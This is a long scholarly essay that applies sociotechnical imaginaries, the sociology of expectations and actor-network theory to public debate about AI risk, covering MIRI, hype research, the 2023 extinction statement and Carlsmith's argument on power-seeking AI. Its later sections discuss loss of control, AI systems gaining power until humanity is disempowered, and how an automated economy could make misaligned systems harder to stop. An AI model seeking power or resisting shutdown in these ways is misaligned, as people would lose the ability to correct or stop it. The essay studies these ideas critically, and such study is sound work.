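In at least one of Oldenburg and Papyshev's own examples, the UK's AI Security Institute, taking catastrophe seriously did not displace other concerns. The institute studies catastrophic risks such as loss of control, and it also works on misuse, bias and the resilience of society. Oldenburg and Papyshev praise this approach as pluralistic and grounded in evidence.

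### One text for each camp

Three documents are very little evidence about three large groups of people. MIRI's call for a halt does not represent everyone who worries about existential risk. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a serious possibility but say there is too little evidence to predict when it might happen. The documents also differ in kind. Andreessen wrote a polemic, while DAIR set out how its staff should do research, so it is unsurprising that DAIR said less about where AI is heading.

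Oldenburg and Papyshev can reply that they offer only a snapshot, and that a founding text is a good place to look for a group's assumptions because its authors have tried to state their whole case. This is reasonable, since philosophers often learn a lot from one well-chosen book. Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading can show that a vision exists and how its parts fit together, but Jasanoff's definition also requires that a group shares the vision and that institutions have stabilised it. "Vanguard vision" might describe MIRI's text better until someone shows how far its ideas have spread.

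A larger sample would help. Bakiner's 302 responses came from people who had a reason to state their position to lawmakers, and Bareis and Katzenbach chose government policy documents. *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026) examines how various groups in Germany, the United States and China shape imaginaries of AI. A similar study of AI safety could compare MIRI with the companies, academic groups and government institutes that work on the same problem, and might find several imaginaries where Oldenburg and Papyshev found one.

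### Whether a feared future can be an imaginary

Jasanoff's definition refers to desirable futures, but nobody at MIRI desires extinction. Taken literally, the definition seems to exclude the vision of AI catastrophe that Oldenburg and Papyshev most want to explain.

*Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making* (Lavorgna, 2024) quotes Jasanoff's remark that imaginaries usually rest on positive visions of progress but go together with "the obverse shared fears of harms" that innovation, or a failure to innovate, might cause. Andreessen fears stagnation because he hopes for abundance. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, MIRI also accepts that a properly aligned AI could be a powerful force for good, so its fear is paired with a hope too.

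Keeping a technology out can also be part of a desirable future. *Dreamscapes of Modernity* has a chapter on Austria, where resistance to certain technologies became part of the national identity. If the world agreed not to build superintelligence, people might similarly come to see that refusal as part of who they are. But Austrians had a nation and its institutions to attach their refusal to, which MIRI's vision lacks.

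Other scholars have widened the concept. *Utopian and Dystopian Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Big Data* (Marčetić and Nolin 2023) applies it to dark visions as well as bright ones. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón 2026), a study of EU policy on AI, defines imaginaries as shared visions of "desirable futures and risks to be avoided" and records the two under separate headings. This is practical, but it makes the concept very broad. If any shared hope or fear about technology counts, it is hard to name a public debate about technology that does not involve an imaginary. *Unboxing the imaginary*, a study of high-tech development, makes a related complaint that the imaginaries scholars describe are often too broad to show how people go about imagining the future.

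### How far the concept has spread

Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited Jasanoff and Kim's 2009 article or their 2015 book. They analysed the 306 that were peer-reviewed articles in English and did more than mention sociotechnical imaginaries in passing. These articles appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which published only one each. Energy was the most common subject, and fewer than ten of the articles dealt with historical imaginaries.

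Hendriks and colleagues see the long list of journals as a sign of the concept's reach, but it could equally mean that many scholars used the concept once, for a single case. Although they warn that applying the concept repeatedly may cut it off from the theory it came from, they think that, on balance, other disciplines have improved it, for example by paying more attention to places and materials. Their search ended before most of the work on AI risk appeared, so their favourable verdict does not cover that work.

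Some of the newer work shows signs of drifting from the original concept. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote Jasanoff's definition in full, but they introduce imaginaries as "rhetorical frames", although the Harvard programme distinguishes imaginaries from problem frames. Oleart and Flores Moleón attribute a reworded version of the 2015 definition to the 2009 article, which is harmless. Treating imaginaries as rhetoric, however, affects the results, because a scholar who does so will be satisfied with reading manifestos, while one who thinks of them as visions that institutions have adopted will also want to see budgets and meeting minutes.

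### Influence and error

Even if a better study showed that MIRI's vision had changed the law in several countries, it would not show that the vision was wrong, because governments act on true warnings as well as false ones.

Bareis and Katzenbach have a defence against this objection. They borrow the communication scholar Vincent Mosco's idea that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". On this view, scholars should explain why a myth matters to people and what it reveals about their hopes, and debunking it would miss the point. The defence works for a national dream of greatness, but less well for the prediction that AI systems will escape human control, because that prediction will turn out to be either true or false, however much it also reveals about the people who make it.

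Writers on AI imaginaries often do not stay neutral. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue against "speculative dogmatism" and want governments to rely mainly on what they can observe. That advice is sound only if the speculative dangers are unlikely, or if people will see them coming in time. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) goes much further and describes ideas about advanced AI as full of unfounded claims. The word "imaginary" makes this departure from neutrality easy to miss, because in everyday English it describes things that do not exist.

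Grba does give reasons that readers can judge separately from the label. One is that nothing suggests a program built to pursue a fixed goal could, by itself, make domination its ultimate purpose. But that assumption is not needed for the argument that Uuk and colleagues restate, in which power is only a means to other goals. Still, an AI safety researcher could answer Grba's objection, and it does not depend on the concept of an imaginary.

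A better case for the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries is that it helps scholars bring out the choices hidden in a vision of the future, which is useful even if the danger from AI is real. Four governments envisioned four different futures for the same technology, so evidence about the technology cannot alone have settled their choices. People who accept MIRI's forecast still have to decide who would control an "off switch" and what sort of world it would protect.

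### A continental idea and an answerable claim

Little of the continental idea survives in this work. Jasanoff and colleagues had already given up Castoriadis's claim that the imaginary creates reality, and Oldenburg and Papyshev do not revive it when they compare three imaginaries and recommend something better. Paskins has a similar doubt about the debt to Charles Taylor, for whom an imaginary can change what anyone in a society is able to imagine. He finds little sign of whether Jasanoff and Kim think their imaginaries can do this. The remaining idea, that people choose among the futures they can picture, is sensible but hardly specific to either philosopher.

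Work on sociotechnical imaginaries does better at making claims that people can dispute or test, though most of these claims are about politics rather than AI. MIRI's staff could dispute the charge of determinism by citing their own proposals. Interviews with officials could show whether a vision of catastrophe made them drop other policies.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose "pragmatic governance", in which governments test policies on a small scale, record the harm that AI systems cause, and revise the rules as they learn. Nuclear regulators did something like this after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest that most AI failures so far have been visible and repeated, so people could improve their oversight before the stakes become too high. They recognise that MIRI expects no second chance after a catastrophic failure, and leave open whether the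 nuclear comparison holds.

That is close to the main disagreement Koçak and colleagues found between LeCun and Yampolskiy, over whether people could recover from AI's failures. Safety researchers could respond with evidence, for instance on whether the failures of weaker systems give useful warning about stronger ones. But Oldenburg and Papyshev took this argument from pragmatist philosophy and the history of nuclear safety, and could have made it without mentioning imaginaries.

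## The sociology of expectations: how promises and warnings about AI take effect

The sociology of expectations is the branch of STS that studies how visions of the future can change what happens. A vision can have this effect before a whole society shares it. It may be enough for one investor to put money into it or one minister to fear it. Scholars from several disciplines set up the Expectations Network in 2002 to study these effects in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology, where results often fell far short of early claims.

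In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) called expectations "constitutive" or "performative", as other STS scholars had called economists' formulas. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people describe the future in a certain way, they and others start to do things, such as investing, that bring that future closer.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

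The field's central mechanism comes from the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, who argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people turn promises about technology into requirements. Someone says that a new technology could do something valuable, and the claim attracts attention and money. For a while the developers can work without showing much. But the promise also gives funders a target to hold them to, and eventually the developers have to produce something. According to Audétat's *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (2022), the result can fall well short of the original promise as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round. If it doesn't persuade them, the money usually goes elsewhere and nobody has to answer for the failure.

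OpenAI's promises have followed a similar path. In 2018 the company announced that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, partly to help it reach AGI. The two companies later reportedly defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits, which turned a promise to humanity into a financial target that one company could hold the other to.

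The mechanism does not always work this way. Audétat describes some technologies that delivered results but lost their funding because they bored venture capitalists or threatened existing businesses, and others that kept receiving money for years without delivering. He argues that popularity matters as well as results, and that funders find it hard to ignore a technology everyone is talking about. In his account, popularity includes concern as well as enthusiasm, so a frightening prediction can help attract funding to the technology it is about.

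Scientists take part in this too. Audétat cites the sociologist Ulrike Felt's study of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and a race with Japan, while Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers mostly kept to the technical details. Felt found that American universities knew they depended on public money and wanted public support, whereas scientists in the other three countries saw no need to address a wider public.

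### Who is certain

People believe promises to different degrees. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance systems, found that certainty depends on how close someone is to producing the knowledge. People who build and test a system have seen what can go wrong and tend to be cautious. Those who use the results, or have committed themselves to them, are more confident. Outsiders and competitors are doubtful, often for moral, economic or political reasons. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory dips in the middle.

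Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, applied MacKenzie's certainty trough to the transplanting of animal organs into people. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy specialists, and held focus groups with the public. Those closest to the research were uncertain about it, as MacKenzie's pattern predicts, but scientists who were looking for investors made confident claims about the same work. Brown and Michael explained this with the post-structuralist idea that a person has no single fixed identity, so the same scientist can doubt the work as a researcher and promote it confidently as an entrepreneur without feeling any contradiction. They also found that the trough narrowed over time, as disappointments became widely known and fewer people remained certain.

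Applied to AI, the trough suggests that ministers and executives who adopt AI will speak about it with more confidence than the people who train the models. It does not suggest that the confident people are wrong, or predict whether the trainers' doubts will be about what their systems can do or about whether anyone can control them.

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, comes closest to a test. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK, centring on 2017 to 2019, and read documents from earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI going back to the 1960s. The specialists did not agree on what AI is, or on whether anyone could define it. They worried that hype would harm their research by leading people to hope for or fear more than the specialists could deliver. Many of them also admitted to exaggerating slightly when they needed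 funding. Brown and Michael had found the same among transplant researchers.

Galanos also used the history to question the idea of "AI winters", the periods when investors lose faith in the field. Work on many applications continued during these periods. He argues that hype moves from one social group to another instead of disappearing.

Galanos had begun by observing that influential people with no technical background in AI were spreading both utopian and apocalyptic ideas about it, while few specialists took part in the debate. That made it easy to treat talk of catastrophe as something outsiders had imposed on the field. It became much harder in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, began to warn the public about extinction. Their warnings are consistent with the certainty trough, in which the makers of a technology can have the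 gravest doubts about it. But critics could no longer dismiss the warning by saying that nobody who understood the technology believed it.

### Warnings that come true and warnings that prevent

An expectation is self-fulfilling if belief in it helps make it come true, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail all withdraw their money. It is self-defeating if belief in it leads people to prevent the expected outcome. The same warning can have either effect, as the history of the atomic bomb shows.

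H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. According to Audétat, the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933 while fleeing Germany, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that others had to develop such a bomb before the Nazis did. In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret so that German scientists could not use them. If they had all agreed, and nobody had done anything more, his warning might have delayed the bomb. But he also urged the American government to act before Germany could. The United States built the bomb. Germany surrendered before the American bomb was ready and never had one of its own.

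Szilard gave physicists and the government much the same facts, but they could respond in different ways. A physicist could hold back a paper, while a government that feared a German bomb had a strong reason to build its own. Anyone who warns about a powerful technology likewise risks encouraging others to build it, because evidence that it is dangerous is often also evidence that it is worth having.

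In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that this has happened with AI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that language models will lead to AGI but wants far more work on AI safety. He says that people who hoped to slow AI down gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His example is a dispute in which Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, reacted angrily and made an agreement with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests only that hype may partly explain why Hegseth was so aggressive. He doesn't show that officials got their opinion of AI from people who warned about it rather than from the companies or from using the models.

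Self-defeating warnings are also hard to judge afterwards, because a warning that works looks like a false alarm. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of the "doomer community" have almost all been wrong. The absence of a disaster alone cannot show whether a warning was wrong, but the people who issued it can claim to have prevented a disaster only if somebody acted on it. No laboratory paused after the open letter of March 2023, so its supporters cannot say that a pause kept people safe.

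### Why gloomy predictions about AI spread

In the 2010s the most popular prediction about AI concerned jobs. Audétat traces it to a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how likely it was that machines could take over each of 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at risk. A headline soon turned this into a prediction that machines would do 47% of all jobs by 2034, and other forecasters announced even larger numbers. When Audétat visited a Swiss high school in 2017, a pupil told him that what he was learning would be useless and that he would have no place in society.

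Audétat's explanation begins with the economy of attention, an idea he takes from the French media theorist Yves Citton. People have limited attention, and more and more things compete for it. From the late 1990s, promoters of new technologies competed for it by promising a bright future in which nanotechnology would cure cancer and stop ageing. Eventually these promises became too optimistic to be credible. Predictions of disruption then seemed more believable and attracted more interest, and investors were happy to move on to AI. This mood lasted until March 2018, when fatal accidents involving self-driving cars and the Cambridge Analytica scandal gave journalists more concrete concerns.

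This is plausible, but Audétat did not measure how the stories spread. His best comparison is with a 2014 study by the Pew Research Center, in which experts expected AI to create about as many jobs as it destroyed. The media almost ignored that study. Audétat thinks the most likely reason is that it contained no striking figure, but it might also be that it was less gloomy. A fairer test would compare a gloomy prediction with a cheerful one that had an equally memorable number.

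His account is also more about jobs than extinction. It suggests why a newspaper might prefer a frightening story about AI to a reassuring one, but it cannot explain why Hinton or Bengio, who were not deciding what to print, came to believe the frightening one.

### Doom in the hype about ChatGPT

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT became a sensation. He collected six companies' web pages presenting their chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent people in or around the technology industry, and 86 *New York Times* articles, all from November 2022 to August 2024. He identified four elements in the hype. Companies presented language models as if they were sources of knowledge, with invitations such as "Ask me anything". Journalists and users then discovered how strange the chatbots could be, most famously when Microsoft's Bing told a reporter to leave his wife. The press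 described a battle between technology giants. Finally, public figures spoke of AI as either an apocalypse or a kind of religious calling.

Bareis found, surprisingly, that the language of battle came more from the *New York Times* than from the companies' leaders. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him. To explain the appeal of the battle, Bareis turns to the French writer Guy Debord, who argued in 1967 that modern people increasingly watch images of life instead of living it. Bareis says that newspaper readers watched the companies compete in the same passive way and that their attention made the spectacle possible, which keeps Debord's idea that watching is a form of participation. But Debord was describing a whole society, and Bareis has evidence only about what people wrote, not about how readers responded.

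In his account the hype peaked in 2023 with the open letter of March and a later statement by the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In early 2022 Galanos wrote that governments saw AI as a narrow technical field, but in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement on extinction in her annual speech. Bareis argues that talk of apocalypse silenced questions about who owns AI models and data, and drew attention away from misinformation. He did not count how often newspapers or politicians discussed those subjects before and after the letter and the statement, so this remains a hypothesis.

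Bareis's definition of hype as the circulation of claims that are "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible" raises a more basic problem. By that definition, nobody can call a warning hype without first judging whether it is plausible, and Bareis does not examine the arguments for AI risk in enough detail to do so. He also says that people who spread hype do not care whether their claims are true. That might describe some of the 17 people on his list, but the list includes Hinton and Bengio as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and public statements are poor evidence that someone is indifferent to the truth.

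Belsunces Gonçalves offers a more economic explanation. He describes a "techno-financial" capitalism in which venture capitalists invest in technologies that do not exist yet, and so benefit from uncertainty about the future. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty found in statements by promoters of AGI, including what AGI means, when it will arrive, how it will make money and whether it will destroy humanity. Together these uncertainties support what he calls "deep hype", in which the promises are so grand and distant that nobody can check them. In his view, warnings of existential risk make the technology seem more important and allow its makers to pose as humanity's guardians.

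This fits some of what technology leaders have said about AGI, but it treats their opponents as allies. Belsunces Gonçalves says that existential risk reinforces calls for unregulated progress, yet one of the people he cites as warning about it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants governments to shut AI development down. He also says the open letter came six days after a Senate hearing, but the hearing took place almost two months after the letter. This error matters because his argument is about how one event fed the next.

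These studies are less independent than they look. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, describes a group of eight scholars who are trying to establish "hype studies" as a field and organised its first conference, in Barcelona in September 2025. Michalec, Galanos, Bareis and Belsunces Gonçalves are all members. They may well agree because they are right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

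### Critics who believe the sales pitch

Critics can also contribute to hype. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. A company exaggerates what its product can do, and critics accept the exaggeration but describe the effects as disastrous rather than beneficial. Both sides tell the public that the product is very powerful. Critics have a motive to do this, because they become more important when the technology seems more powerful.

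In an older case, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that children would one day develop outside the womb, and Aldous Huxley mocked such promises in *Brave New World* in 1932. Audétat observes that the satire made Haldane's prediction famous.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had made a related objection in 2007, when ethicists were debating what nanotechnology might do to human nature. An ethicist would first suppose that people might some day enhance their brains, and a few sentences later would ask what society should do about enhanced brains. Bareis quotes Nordmann's phrase for this shift from "if" to "when", a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". Nordmann and others also asked whether studying the ethics of an implausible technology makes it more credible, and whether it takes time away from urgent problems.

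Some writers on AI risk do make this mistake. They say that superintelligence might arrive and then discuss only how to survive it, without arguing that it will arrive. But people can take precautions against something without assuming that it will happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Uuk and colleagues treated loss of control as a possibility, rating it only "weakly plausible" and explaining what was wrong with the evidence. Nordmann's objection is a good reason to ask how likely such an event is, but it provides no method for estimating the likelihood.

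Vinsel's charge that critics spread hype when they repeat a company's claims also depends on whether those claims are exaggerated. If a company says its system can find weaknesses in other people's software, and it can, a critic who worries about this is well informed.

The same goes for the suspicion that warnings serve the companies that build AI. Companies can profit from a true warning as well as a false one, so their interest is only a reason to check the forecast with someone else. AI companies also don't always benefit from predictions of catastrophe, which may attract investors but also attract legislators. Bareis reports that the Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, which would have made large companies test their models for safety and accept legal liability for catastrophic harm. Large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in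 2024.

Bareis recommends ignoring people who spread hype, because even calling their claims implausible gives them attention. He says critics should instead attack their right to speak. This may be sensible advice for dealing with a publicity campaign, but applied to AI safety researchers it comes close to refusing to talk to them. They could defend the plausibility of their forecasts, but can do little if critics object that they should not have been asked.

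### Whether investors paid for promises or performance

Some claims in this literature can be checked by late 2026. Bareis wrote that the chatbot hype seemed to be past its peak, though he acknowledged that he had not looked at investment. Belsunces Gonçalves claimed that belief in AGI keeps attracting money "often without delivering tangible progress". If he was right, investment should have kept growing while the technology progressed little.

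Investment did grow. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when it raised money in April 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The peak had not passed when Bareis thought it had, at least among investors.

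But the technology had also advanced a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported the same month that public models succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of these are software tasks, and the results do not show that AGI has arrived, but they are tangible progress by any ordinary standard. They also weaken Marcus's case. He wrote in the summer of 2025 that language models did well at apprentice-level coding, but that he could hardly find a field in which they worked without human intervention.

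It is harder to say whether investors were paying for promises or performance, because the two rose together. The order of events offers some evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million users by February 2023, so it was already popular when Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership in January. But *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their original price within a week of the sale and then risen to about 45% above it. The abilities of its models can hardly have fallen and risen again in a fortnight, so guesses about the future must account for much of that movement, as they do with most shares.

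Van Lente's older theory explains this better than deep hype does. Developers made large promises, delivered enough to satisfy their funders, and received more money to attempt something larger. The theory leaves open whether the next promise or warning will prove true. But each round that produces a working system makes it harder to dismiss a warning about AI on the ground that whoever issued it took the companies' claims seriously.

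## Actor-network theory: who or what acts in accounts of dangerous AI

Before a warning about AI changes a law or a budget, scientists sign it, journalists shorten it, and officials quote it for their own purposes. Scholars can use actor-network theory to trace what each person does to the warning. Two articles, one from 2023 and one from 2026, also apply the theory to the idea that an AI system could act against its makers, and both reject the idea. One might expect users of the theory to take it seriously, since for about forty years they have written about scallops, speed bumps and doors as things that act.

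### Actants and shared action

In the sense that Latour and Callon adapted from Greimas, an actant is anything, human or not, that affects what happens in an account. Latour's example was the speed bump, or "sleeping policeman", which has no intentions but slows drivers as a police officer would. Venturini (2023), in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Latour never thought humans and non-humans were the same. A speed bump is useful because it costs less than an officer and works all night.

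Latour also held that no actant acts alone. In the American debate about guns, where one side blames the shooter and the other blames the weapon, he argued that a person holding a gun is a different agent from the same person without it, and that the gun changes too once somebody holds it. He took a similar view of the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Latour saw humans on both sides of what people described as a contest between man and machine, because the computer relied on a long history of recorded games and on the work of hundreds of programmers.

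### Four steps in a French bay

Callon's study of St Brieuc Bay shows how one group gets others to act with it. In the early 1970s three marine biologists returned from Japan, where they had seen people raise scallop larvae on collectors (net bags hung in the sea). They wanted to try the method in the bay, where the scallop stock was shrinking.

Callon calls the biologists' first step problematisation, which means defining a problem so that others cannot solve it without you. The biologists asked whether the local scallops would anchor themselves to collectors. They argued that the fishermen's income, their colleagues' knowledge and the scallops' survival all depended on the answer. The question became what Callon calls an obligatory passage point, something all the parties had to go through to get what they wanted.

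Interessement means placing something between possible allies and whatever might draw them away. The net bags did this physically, by keeping starfish away from the larvae. The biologists used meetings and graphs of the falling stock to do the same with the fishermen's representatives.

Enrolment follows if the allies accept their roles. Some larvae anchored, and the biologists' colleagues accepted the result once the biologists acknowledged earlier work on the subject. In the last step, mobilisation, a few spokesmen come to represent a much larger group. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen.

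Then both the scallops and the fishermen stopped cooperating. In later years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the biologists had been protecting.

### One sentence and its signatories

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was, or what anyone should do about it.

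The problematisation relied mostly on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, because people already expect governments to deal with both. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that reducing the risk would require global action, as nuclear weapons had. The center also wanted to make the subject respectable. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble to the statement said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming absurd.

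This only partly fits Callon's first step. The biologists made their research programme the passage point, so anyone who accepted the problem also needed them. But a government could fully agree with the extinction statement without ever speaking to the Center for AI Safety.

The sentence's shortness served as interessement. Unlike the open letter of March 2023, the sentence called for no specific concessions from laboratories, so company heads could sign it beside researchers who wanted to restrain them. Hendrycks's organisation also said that the harm AI was already doing needed attention, which answered in advance the complaint that talk of extinction was a distraction.

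The press release gave the signatories different roles. It presented Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists, and others as having written standard textbooks. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei appeared as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warning about their own industry. Meta's leaders did not sign. Signatures from professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology made the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war more credible, and signatures from Chinese universities made it harder to dismiss the warning as an American worry.

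Mobilisation made these people spokespeople for AI science. Callon compares counting larvae to counting votes, and the center treated signatures much like votes, confirming each one by email or personal contact. But nobody had elected the signatories or drawn them at random from their field, and other experts disagreed with them. The press release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, which added the public to those the signatories spoke for.

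### How two leaders repeated it

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the warning at a press conference on 12 June, saying that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". They had made a weaker claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and a person can agree with that while thinking extinction much less likely than a nuclear war. Guterres also left out pandemics and connected the warning with generative AI, which people were already using, whereas the press release had referred to advanced future systems.

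The first of these changes came before Guterres, in the headline of the center's own press release, which described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud 2023) then attributed to Guterres himself a comparison that Guterres had attributed to scientists. Within two weeks, a claim about priorities had become a claim about the size of a danger, with the UN's authority behind it. Guterres used this claim to support his own project, a high-level advisory body on AI, according to the Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*.

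Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted the sentence exactly in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, but she too used it for her own purposes. She urged the European Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly and proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to start-ups to train AI models, a surprising offer after a warning about extinction. Callon would call this translation, because the signatories gained an important ally and she enlisted them in a plan for European leadership in AI.

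Bareis and Ackerl cite von der Leyen's speech as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI is shaping policy and creating "political lock-in effects". The speech is weak evidence for this, because in it she reminded her audience that she had promised a law on AI for her first hundred days in office, which began in 2019. The statement may have made the AI Act seem more urgent, but it cannot explain why she proposed it. The two leaders' words also don't show how the statement reached them, whether through newspapers, advisers or the signatories. An actor-network study would need drafts and interviews to find out.

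An actor-network account would also look for defections. Altman had signed the statement, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. Like the fishermen's delegates, he had agreed to a long-term aim, but this did not commit his company to supporting a particular restriction.

AI safety researchers could also use this kind of study. Anyone can compare successive versions of the claim, and the later versions need more evidence than the original.

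### One word for many systems

The word "AI" made these changes easier to miss. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for two decades at Xerox's research centre in California, asks in *The uncontroversial "thingness" of AI* (2023) how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even while arguing about it. She thinks this is partly because of the arguments themselves. People who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world both speak of one object with powers of its own, so each new dispute makes that object seem more solid. This encourages investment in whatever companies sell as AI. Suchman accepts that the techniques exist, but wants critics to say which technique they mean, where people use it and with what effects.

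Her complaint fits the extinction statement well. The center meant future systems, Guterres meant generative AI, and von der Leyen described "a general technology" with civilian and military uses. They could appear to agree because they used the same word.

Suchman's criticism is less damaging to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith specifies which systems worry him instead of treating AI as one thing. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand, roughly as well as people do, what would follow from gaining power over humans. Carlsmith expects many AI systems to lack these properties, and thinks some of those may help people manage the dangerous ones. Suchman could still object that in 2021 nobody could study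 an example of the systems he described.

### Whether machines can break away

Venturini, who had written several articles with Latour, tried to work out what Latour would have thought of ChatGPT, which appeared less than two months after his death in October 2022. Latour had written little about AI, mainly a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Latour suggested a Turing test for shovelling. He said anyone could tell a worker with a spade from an earth-moving machine, because people build machines to be more powerful than themselves. He did not see why anyone should conclude from this "that machines are escaping us, and dominating us". He also thought the Turing test was misleading because it cuts both the person and the machine off from everything that normally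 helps them think.

Venturini applies this to language models. A model depends on the people who wrote the text it learned from, on workers who label data, often for low pay in poorer countries, and on engineers, investors and the people who rate its answers. Even "unsupervised" learning only moves the human work somewhere else. He therefore dismisses the singularity, which he defines as the moment when AI breaks free from its creators, and writes that in the history of technology "nothing ever breaks free from anything".

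He worries about advertising instead. He predicts that people will use AI to produce whatever recommendation algorithms promote, that companies will train new models on the results, and that the cycle will serve to hold people's attention. Researchers could test this by examining the models' training data and output.

The case against the singularity is weaker, because an AI system could depend on people without being under their control. A dictator depends on soldiers, cooks and tax collectors, but may still be very hard to remove, because they would all have to refuse to obey at about the same time. Safety researchers who warn of a loss of control claim that people might be unable to stop an AI system without unacceptable losses, not that it could do without electricity. Carlsmith notes that an automated economy might make misaligned systems harder to stop, because they could then use infrastructure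 that relies less on human workers.

Machines' dependence on people has already changed in part. Venturini explained in 2023 that machines can improve without human examples only where success is easy to define, as in chess. Companies have since trained language models on many mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. People still choose the problems and build the machines, but they no longer have to judge every answer.

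Venturini's advice to "follow the network" is still sound despite these objections. He thinks people who fear a rogue machine will look for solutions in mathematics or engineering, while those who see AI as an industry will turn to laws, economic incentives and protest. Many safety researchers want both kinds of solution. To shut down a dangerous system, they need to know which data centres, suppliers and staff keep it running, and which of these its operators could replace.

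### Power-seeking without plans

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties he lists; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

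*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the social theory journal *Thesis Eleven*, adapts the term "power-seeking" from this debate to actor-network theory. It keeps the ordinary meaning of power, the ability to have strong effects or to control others, and the worry that people may lose influence over their lives to systems that do not serve their interests. But it defines power-seeking as the tendency of any non-human actor to extend what it is already doing in ways that would increase its power. The actor does not need a plan, an objective or an understanding of its situation, so chatbots, missiles and even regulations can seek power in this sense.

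The concept of power-seeking is meant to repair two weaknesses in actor-network theory. Latour told researchers to attribute agency to a thing only if they could point to traces it had left, which makes it hard to discuss power that nobody has yet gained. Marxist critics had also complained that his followers neglect capitalism and other lasting forms of domination. The concept lets researchers ask which actors are likely to become more powerful, and at whose expense. This is awkward for the article, because it criticises predictions of AI catastrophe as speculation about machines that do not exist, but then recommends studying "future states of power that produce no observable traces".

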